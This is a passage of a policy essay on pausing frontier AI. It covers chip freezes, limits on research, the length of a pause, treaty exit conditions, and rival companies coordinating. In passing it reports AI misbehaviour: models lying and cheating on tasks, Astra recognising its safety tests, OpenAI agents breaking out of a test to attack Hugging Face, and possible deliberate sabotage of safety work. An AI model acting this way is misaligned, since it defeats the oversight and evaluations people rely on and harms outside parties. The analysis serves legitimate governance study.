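People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents did much worse when they had to run a whole project. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of credits and computing power, and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half their credits unspent.

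### What a pause on chips alone could achieve

A rough calculation shows what METR's finding could mean for algorithms. Suppose Anthropic's training runs grow fourfold a year, close to the long-run rate for notable models, and its algorithms used to improve threefold, for a 12-fold yearly gain in effective computing power. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective computing power, progress at twice the speed needs a gain of 12^2 = 144-fold a year. The chips still supply only a factor of four, so the algorithms must supply

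144 ÷ 4 = 36-fold a year

With METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old speed, the computing requirement would fall about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold fall would take two and a half years, compared with 15 months in the first case.

Anthropic achieved this with a growing supply of chips, however, and a freeze would take that away. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year and a freeze eventually cuts their growth to 30% on a logarithmic scale, they would improve by

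10^0.3 ≈ 2-fold a year

and a 100-fold fall would take nearly seven years instead of two. That is a large benefit from restricting one input. But it is also the yearly doubling that, over 20 years, would give existing chips a million times their present effective computing power. A ban on new chips with no other restriction looks good for several years and poor for several decades.

Automation could shorten even that. A company with a fixed number of chips could move some from serving customers to running research agents. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The agents would still need computing power to test their ideas, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects it could become a tighter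 constraint as other bottlenecks ease. In the AI Futures Project's model, extra coding labour can increase research effort at most 15-fold.

The worst case for a chip freeze is that AI research starts to accelerate itself. Economists describe this with a number, r, such that doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above one, AI systems that do the research can keep speeding it up without more chips. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. Ho's higher rate for algorithmic progress raises them, and the dependence on scale lowers them. He thinks runaway progress probably won't happen, but gives about a 15% chance to 100,000-fold progress in a single year after AI research is automated. That would reduce a requirement of 10^24 FLOP to 10^19. Phil Trammell is more doubtful. In a report that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises, he suggests that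 the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

### Restricting the research itself

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, MIRI, August 2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. This is only slightly exaggerated, since algorithmic efficiency doubles within a few months if it grows tenfold a year. But a limit on computing power with a wide safety margin could last a year or two without restrictions on research.

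MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number and fewer than many factories employ. Barnett suggests that governments could keep a register of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A state that recruited many of them for a secret programme would have trouble hiding their disappearance. The scheme would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to take part, and interviews couldn't prove that a military laboratory wasn't working on AI. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too.

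Inspectors would also learn little from interviews about work that agents do. They could again use chips to monitor this work, because an agent uses computing power for every step, while a person can think about a better algorithm without leaving any trace. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest users used about ten times as much. Inspectors with access to a company's records could see activity on that scale, but they would still have to work out which of it was forbidden.

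Governments could also limit the size of experiments without restricting ideas. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, researchers who can't run large experiments will often not learn which ideas work at scale. Such a limit would need the same inspections as a limit on training and would avoid most of the free speech conflict that a ban on publishing would cause. It would do little to slow improvements in data or in methods for small models. Still, it seems the most practical restriction to start with, and much easier to enforce than a list of prohibited topics.

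None of the precedents fits very well. The biologists' pause on recombinant DNA was voluntary, short and narrow, and governments that kept nuclear weapons research secret could also control uranium and plutonium. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Those inspectors counted missiles and visited known sites, which is closer to inspecting data centres than to checking what scientists are working on. AI companies already withhold their best methods. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster". Governments could more easily require that kind of secrecy than end the research behind it.

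Restrictions on algorithms would cause considerable losses. According to *The Price of Progress*, the price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, and better algorithms account for about a factor of three. People who use existing models would lose some of these savings if the restrictions covered methods that make both training and inference cheaper. The restrictions would also hinder alignment researchers, because a method that makes a model easier to train or control often makes it more useful. Barnett wants narrow restrictions, aimed at general-purpose capabilities, but leaves their exact scope to others.

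### What governments could not undo later

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily each could be reversed. Four look reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches that need far less computing power, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive without human help.

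Several of these problems make the others worse. Better algorithms, for example, make a small stock of untracked chips more dangerous. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but with a lower limit they would have to inspect many more owners.

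A dangerous model would be harder to deal with than a dangerous method. It could run on a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. No one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters. If the model could do AI research by itself, registering human researchers would achieve little.

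There is no agreed sign that any of these limits is close. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how capable a model will be before developers train it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early. That conclusion is unsurprising, since his employer campaigns for a halt, and the same uncertainty means he can't show that waiting another year would be fatal. But the measures he asks for now are much milder than a halt. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent from large data centres instead of buying chips directly, and fund monitoring tools that can withstand attack by a state. A government would need nearly all of these measures to carry out a pause, and would lose little by adopting them if it later decided against one.

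## How long safety research would need

If governments limited computing power but not research, better algorithms would probably undo the limit within a few years. That may or may not be enough time for safety research. Proposed pauses range from six months to several decades. The staged pause that the 2023 commenter described would last 20 years, as would the one proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI.

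| Length | Who proposes it | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|
| At least six months | The 2023 open letter | Time to write shared safety protocols |
| An extra year or two | Amodei | Time to study and improve the kind of models that exist now |
| About ten years | The hardwired pause | Partly how long the new chips could keep frontier training out of reach |
| 20 years at first | The 2023 commenter and *A Narrow Path* | Time for long-term safety research and new institutions |
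| "Potentially decades" | Scher and colleagues at MIRI | However long it takes to solve alignment |

These lengths are hard to compare directly. Amodei hopes to gain his year or two of delay by slowing down while training continues. MIRI sets no time limit and would keep the halt in place until researchers had solved the problem. It accepts that five years might lower the risk a lot, but doesn't trust that to be enough.

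### How hard alignment is

Amodei expects a short delay to help because he thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to improve what AI companies already do in day-to-day operations, alignment, testing and interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model. Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for a company racing towards superintelligence.

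MIRI thinks the problem is too fundamental for developers to solve just by working carefully. A model's goals emerge from training rather than being written by developers, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that companies haven't solved even much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, which would prevent researchers from learning from their mistakes in the usual way.

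Evidence from 2026 suggests that a quick solution is unlikely. Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and AI agents from several companies have hacked outside organisations. In August, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would seriously misbehave from "very low" to "low".

Interpretability is also some way from giving a clear answer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an approach that tries to list every concept, or feature, a model uses to produce its output. With a complete list, researchers could predict the model's behavior much better. Most interpretability researchers take this general approach, but they haven't agreed on a definition of success precise enough for a treaty. A more ambitious approach, which many AI developers consider intractable, would extract a model's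 algorithms and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements.

Given this record, it is hard to believe that anyone will know how to align superintelligence by 2028. Lifland doesn't believe it either, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to have AI speed up safety research. But the record doesn't show that alignment needs decades, since researchers have had capable agents to study for only a short time and a young field can move quickly.

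Some of the disagreement about how long a pause should last comes from different goals. Amodei said in September that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants developers to know with high confidence how to build such systems safely before they build them. Both could be right, since a year of work might halve a risk without coming close to eliminating it. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers would solve the easier problems first.

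### Whether researchers need stronger models

Belrose objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that alignment research needs feedback from real systems. She argued that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and, by her account, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions and let plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

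One reply was that MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether alignment is easy, because MIRI would also have failed if the problem were hard. Critics also questioned the successes that Belrose credited to experiments, such as training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. This training may teach a model to play a nicer character without changing what it would do given more power. If so, researchers can get plenty of feedback and still draw the wrong conclusion. During a pause, researchers could also keep studying the best model that existed when it began.

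Amodei agrees that researchers need real models to study, but he now thinks a pause would be useful. He thought the models of 2023 were too simple to justify one, but he calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers already have more than enough to study during a pause of some years. Belrose's argument would apply again once they had learned most of what they could from these models. This supports Karnofsky's proposal to stop at one level, learn what can be learned there, and then go a little further.

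Bostrom builds the same idea into his models of when to launch superintelligence. He supposes that safety research makes moderate progress until the real system exists, then gets a "windfall" because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, returns to its earlier pace for several years, and then becomes very slow. If this is right, a pause is most valuable after developers have built the system and before they deploy it. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up development beforehand can even be worthwhile, because it brings the windfall sooner.

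This is risky because developers would be keeping a finished and possibly misaligned superintelligence in a laboratory while they studied it. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test and attacked Hugging Face. A much more capable system might do far worse, or other people might steal it. The research gains would be valuable, but it seems safer to get some of them from weaker models than to wait for the strongest one.

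### How much of the research AI could do

Carlsmith thinks the time gained by a pause should mainly go to automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the alignment work. He thinks human researchers are too few and too slow. He argues that automation is no substitute for a pause, because AI systems would still need time even if they did nearly all the work.

How much time depends on the parts that AI can't speed up. Suppose that a research programme would take people ten years, and that AI does four-fifths of the work ten times as fast. People still spend as long as before on the remaining fifth, which includes deciding what to study and whether to believe the results. The programme then takes

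10 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) = 2.8 years

and infinitely fast AI would only reduce this to two years. If AI can speed up just half of the work, the programme takes 5.5 years.

For now, AI agents can finish many short research tasks but do badly at running a whole project, so they can't replace the people who combine those tasks into a project.

Alignment may also be harder to automate than research into better models. An agent can try thousands of new training methods and keep the ones that raise a benchmark score. Honesty is harder to measure, because a method that seems to make a model honest may only have made it better at recognising tests. METR's finding that AI has greatly accelerated progress at Anthropic rests largely on tasks that are easy to check, so safety research may not have sped up as much. A misaligned agent could also do poor safety work on purpose, and MIRI doubts that systems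 weak enough to trust could solve the hardest problems.

A pause would at least free some chips. In the company that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models, capability research uses 50% of the computing power and safety 5%. If a pause transferred the whole 50% to safety, safety research would have eleven times as much computing power. On the paper's assumption that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power, it would go

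√11 ≈ 3.3 times as fast

and a ten-year programme would take about three years. A company would probably rather use the freed chips for customers, so governments would have to require the transfer. They would also have to permit some training, since many alignment experiments involve changing a model and seeing how it behaves.

### How long institutions need

AI can do little to speed up legislation or treaty negotiations. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in 2023 that new governance would take longer than the six-month pause it had called for. Finke allows five years to set up an international organisation and have it propose conditions for ending a pause.

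Finke's model for this is the agreement that protected the ozone layer. In 1985, states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and deferred binding limits. They agreed on the limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for states to wait like that. He would impose restrictions at the start and put off only the decision about how to lift them.

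Governments can build institutions while researchers work on alignment, so the two periods overlap. If research needed two years and institutions five, the pause would have to last five. But governments could start setting up regulators and inspectors and passing liability laws now, and each year of preparation before the pause would make it a year shorter.

### A toy model of the best length

A toy model makes it easier to see how these estimates interact. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25% if developers carry on today, and that safety research can gradually reduce it towards 5% but no lower. After t years of pause, the risk in percentage points is

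R(t) = 5 + 20 × e^(−t/T)

where T measures how slowly research works. After T years, it has removed about 63% of the risk that it can remove. Suppose also that every year of pause does as much harm as adding 0.5 points of risk, because people die of diseases that better AI might have cured and other dangers continue. It is worth waiting until another year of research would remove less than 0.5 points:

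(20 ÷ T) × e^(−t/T) = 0.5

which gives a best length of

t = T × ln(40 ÷ T)

For T = 10, the best pause lasts about 14 years. If research is much faster, with T = 2, it lasts about six years, because most of the benefit arrives early. If research is very slow, with T = 40, the best length is zero. Even at the start, research removes only 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 points a year, which is no more than the harm from a year of pausing, and it slows down from there.

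The next table adds the remaining risk to the cost of waiting, so lower numbers are better. With no pause, the total is 25.

| Length of pause | Fast research (T = 2) | Medium (T = 10) | Very slow (T = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| 2 years | 13.4 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| 10 years | 10.1 | 17.4 | 25.6 |
| 20 years | 15.0 | 17.7 | 27.1 |
| 40 years | 25.0 | 25.4 | 32.4 |

A six-month pause achieves little unless research is fast. A ten-year pause does well if research is fast or medium, and loses only 0.6 points if it is very slow. A government that had no idea how quickly research would go might therefore choose a pause of about ten years, if it could enforce one that long.

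In this model, the best pause length rises with T to a peak of just under 15 years, when T is about 15, and then falls. People who are pessimistic about alignment research tend to want the longest pauses, and the model supports them only up to that peak. If each year of pausing loses 0.5 points, no speed of research would justify a 20-year pause.

Speeding up research can make a longer pause worthwhile. If AI and extra chips made research 3.3 times as fast, T would fall from 40 to about 12, and the best pause length would rise from zero to about 14 years. Starting from T = 10, the same speed-up would cut the best length from 14 years to about eight.

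All of this is very sensitive to the assumed cost of waiting.

| Cost of each year | T = 2 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 9 years | 30 years | 64 years |
| 0.5 points | 6 years | 14 years | No pause |
| 1 point | 5 years | 7 years | No pause |

How long a pause is justified also depends on the starting risk. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. If research could reduce the risk from 95% to 5%, even very slow research would justify a pause of about 60 years at the middle cost. MIRI's "decades" make sense given its estimate of the risk, but someone who puts the starting risk at 25% can reject them without thinking that alignment is easy.

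The smooth curve may be the least realistic part. If alignment depends on one breakthrough that takes 15 years, research might reduce the risk very little for the first 14, and a government that judged the pause by yearly progress would end it too soon.

### What each year of waiting costs

The harm of 0.5 points lies between two estimates that Carlsmith uses. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person's risk of dying that year is 0.75%. He puts the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might use a figure near 0.75 points, and someone who cares mainly about future generations might use one near 0.1.

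Carlsmith concludes that a pause is worth continuing while it removes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk a year. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction for some years, though maybe not for decades. Waiting would become more harmful if existing AI made biological attacks easier, and less harmful if it led to better medicine or defences.

Bostrom, who counts only people alive today, gets the same pattern as the toy model. The next table shows the delays he finds best when the starting risk is 50%. In the last column, people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before.

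| Risk removed by each year of research | All years of life count equally | 3% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 12 months | 12 months |

If all years count equally, very slow research again argues for launching at once. With discounting, it argues for a wait of 29 years, because the prize is worth less. At a 3% discount, the 1,400 years of life that Bostrom expects from successful superintelligence are worth only about 33, and the 40 that people have left without it about 18. Launching at once then beats never launching only if the risk is below

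1 − 18 ÷ 33 ≈ 45%

instead of 97%. At a starting risk of 50%, it pays to wait even for slow improvements.

Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. The true rate for the world's population is Carlsmith's figure of 0.75%, since most deaths come late in life. Using 0.75% in the example with 10% yearly progress roughly doubles the best delay, from about nine years to 20. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because people alive today would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. But the correction is still large enough that the model supports short pauses much less than it first appears to.

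People would also prefer different launch dates out of self-interest. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. If a treatment for ageing were coming without superintelligence, almost everyone could wait, and Bostrom suggests that a delay of 50 years might then make sense. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the timing to them.

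Economists have made a different case against waiting. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed the model behind it in 2020 and developed it with Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the earlier version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they pay for more protection. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk for a while.

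Background risk is a strong argument against stopping for ever. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a civilisation that stood still for 1,000 years would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them. The argument is much weaker against a 20-year pause, which would carry a risk of about 2%. It also works best for dangers that build up over time, such as the threat of nuclear war. If the main danger comes from the single step of building superintelligence, hurrying towards that step doesn't reduce the danger. People could also keep getting richer during a pause by using existing AI.

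### A date or a condition

An agreement can end on a set date or when its signatories meet an exit condition. Finke looked at eight international agreements and related treaties on weapons and the environment, and found none set to end once a particular goal was achieved. The START treaty on nuclear weapons ran for 15 years with an option to extend. Many of the others have no end date and let a country leave after giving notice, sometimes only if extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests.

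Finke grades ways of relaxing an AI agreement by how well each tracks the real risk, how easily signatories can verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether it has worked before.

| When restrictions ease | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When no AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
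| When a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When the world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the pause is simple, but it may arrive before researchers have made any progress. Developers who expect the restrictions to end can prepare, for example by stockpiling chips, which makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. A count of AI incidents seems easy to check, but a period with few incidents involving restricted models is weak evidence of what unrestricted ones would do. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause incidents deliberately.

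MIRI's conditions combine several of these ideas. MIRI wants an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. These conditions cover the right dangers but are vague. For example, they don't specify how many experts make a consensus, or what happens if the Chinese experts agree and the American ones don't.

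A developer can pass more precise tests without being safe. Finke describes a trial of safeguards in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its restrictions too early.

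To model the value of imperfect tests, Bostrom assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk of catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time, so the tests barely distinguish them. A system with a 95% risk would pass all three about once in 8,000 attempts. Bostrom concludes that a plan that responds to test results is better than any date chosen in advance, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on the results. But he assumes that the system doesn't recognise the tests, and Astra often recognised when it was being tested.

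Conditions for ending a pause can also be too strict. Carlsmith objects to advocates who would wait for a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, because the downsides of waiting continue until then. In the toy model, research can't reduce the risk below 5%, so a treaty that required it to fall below 1% would never end. With T = 10, the best time to end the pause is when the risk has fallen to 10%, even though another decade would reduce it further. A sensible condition would therefore consider both how much danger remains and how much another year is likely to help, though no one can measure either today.

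Finke recommends combining a time limit with exit conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose exit conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

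The five-year term is a reasonable compromise given how little anyone knows, but two extra years may be too few. With T = 10, seven years would remove only about half of the avoidable risk. The organisation could propose sensible conditions too late for them to be met before the agreement expires.

### Who decides that the conditions are met

How long a pause lasts depends partly on what happens when the parties disagree. Under Finke's plan, an extension needs their agreement, so a country that wants to resume can refuse and let the pause expire, possibly too early. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until the council changes it by consensus, so either the United States or China can keep it going alone, possibly forever. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could be enough to approve the next stage, so that no single country could block it.

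Governments could appoint a council of experts to judge the evidence, but Finke thinks the experts might be more or less cautious than the governments, or weigh the dangers differently, for example by caring more about an AI takeover than about unemployment. States would be reluctant to sign an agreement that gave the experts this decision, so Finke would let the organisation propose conditions and leave the states to accept them. He also suggests surveying American and Chinese experts now about the risks and the most promising ways to reduce them. He expects contradictory answers at first, but a survey would be cheap and might reveal some agreement.

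Whoever decides when to end the pause will face pressure from AI companies, which will try to technically meet any condition for resuming whether or not they have reduced the danger, and from groups that benefit from the pause, which may insist that nothing is ever safe enough. The companies shouldn't make the decision, because they would profit from resuming while other people would bear most of the risk.

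Carlsmith thinks a regulator could examine safety cases reasonably well within one country. Companies would submit them in confidence, which would keep their methods secret from competitors. Aviation and medicine already work much like this. A neutral examiner is much harder to find between rival powers. If an American company had to show its best methods to an international body with Chinese staff, American officials would assume that China would soon have them. Any secret project could then use those methods to catch up, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last.

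Countries could avoid this by sharing all their methods openly, but the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms. They could also agree to stop without any procedure for starting again, but Carlsmith thinks fewer countries would accept that. He hopes AI-assisted evaluation might one day let inspectors check a safety case without learning the secrets in it.

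## What rival companies would need in order to slow down together

Carlsmith thinks that within one country, a regulator could check companies' safety cases. No American regulator yet has both the authority and the expertise to decide when a model is too dangerous to build, so a slowdown in the United States currently depends on the companies themselves.

### Why no company wants to go first

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, share a market worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other slows down, the racing company takes 3 points from its rival. Each company that races also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers both companies' results by 2 points. The table gives A's result first.

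| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together and get 5 points each than both race and get 1 each. But whatever B does, A gains a point by racing (3 from the market, minus 2 for the added danger), and the same is true of B, so if each decides alone, both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

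The dilemma disappears if a company thinks its own work is dangerous enough. If the added danger from racing lowered A's payoff by more than 3 points, A would slow down even alone. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and should therefore keep going.

An agreement is easier to keep if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose the points in the table are monthly, and both companies promise to slow down for a year as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains 1 point a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, and then loses 4 a month compared with keeping the agreement. If the rival notices after one month, the cheat ends up with

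1 − 4 × 11 = −43

points. If it takes ten months, the cheat comes out 2 points ahead. A fixed end date also weakens the agreement, since a company that cheats in the last month has nothing to fear. Its rival can foresee this and cheat a month earlier.

Retaliation works less well if a short lead becomes permanent. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. Rodriguez argues that a competitor whose AI could do all its research might make several months' progress in that month.

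A law can change the payoffs directly. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability p and fine it F points, racing no longer pays once

p × F > 1

If a company has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed 2 points to deter it from cheating. If the chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed 10 points, the value of the whole market. A law also covers companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. If five companies in a voluntary agreement each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five would is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

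### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for an agreement between companies comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models and holds back related research. It also restricts access to similar models already in use.
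3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume once they meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The 2023 open letter asked everyone to stop at once for at least six months. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, companies would stop only when a test found something dangerous, and could stop more than once. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. These are large gaps, because a company that wanted to carry on could argue that its model was different.

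They describe four ways to bring such pauses about.

| Version | Why a company would pause | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Companies can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | May break competition law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | Companies must trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions |
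| Legal requirement | The law | A regulator | Takes time, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, though they wanted governments to require pauses eventually. The auditor would test every company's models, tell the other companies when a model failed, and decide when work could resume.

Alaga and Schuett also describe ways the plan could go wrong. A company could train its models to pass the tests, or release a version that differs from the one the auditor tested. The leading company might raise a false alarm to hold back its rivals, or a trailing company might raise one to catch up. Safety research during a pause can also make models more capable. Private tests and whistleblower schemes would help with some of these problems, and cloud providers could refuse computing power to companies that broke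 a pause. Alaga and Schuett were cautiously optimistic. They worried about developers manipulating the tests, but models have since learned to recognise tests without being trained to, which makes the plan's first step less reliable than they assumed.

### Which parts companies have tried

Testing for dangerous capabilities is now routine, and companies have sometimes paused their own work. They have not adopted the third step, in which a dangerous result at one company stops similar work at the others. Anthropic's Mythos model was an obvious occasion for such a stop. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld it from the public for some months, but OpenAI went on to build Astra, which was also extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, testers told OpenAI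 after its training pause that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together on a safety evaluation in 2025, but the International Center for Law & Economics notes that it covered only models that were already public. Testing released models can improve testing methods, but it comes too late to stop a company from building a dangerous model.

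Embedded evaluators come closer to the mutual auditor. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

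Mowshowitz welcomes both arrangements but says the evaluators don't get the full employee-like access the companies promised. He notes that full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has trade secrets to protect.

METR now has people in both companies. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, Alaga and Schuett thought it was the only organisation that could act as a mutual auditor. But its agreements don't give it the auditor's main power, which is to make one company stop because of what it found at another. Redactions need not prevent that, since a rival only has to know whether a company broke the rules, not how its algorithms work. Delays are a bigger problem. In the two-company example, an agreement that works if cheating is discovered after one month fails if discovery takes ten months.

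### The July letter and the September statements

Many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. The letter noted that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

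Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Mowshowitz quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are from the first day and use staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are weak evidence of what most employees think. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, was notably absent.

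Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger. Its mild wording probably helped it attract so many senior signatories, since they could sign without agreeing on how great the risk was or when to act.

On 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals within hours of his first essay. A few days later, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. The chief executives' statements showed that several rivals were willing to discuss a slowdown, but did not commit any company to a limit, a starting date or a way of checking the others.

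### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had made a more specific offer on 4 June, saying it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the offer, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats the release as evidence that leading companies won't slow down voluntarily while competition is intense. The release did not strictly break Anthropic's word, because nobody had met its condition. But a conditional offer requires nothing of a company until a rival accepts, and OpenAI's policy document that week left the pace of AI to elected governments.

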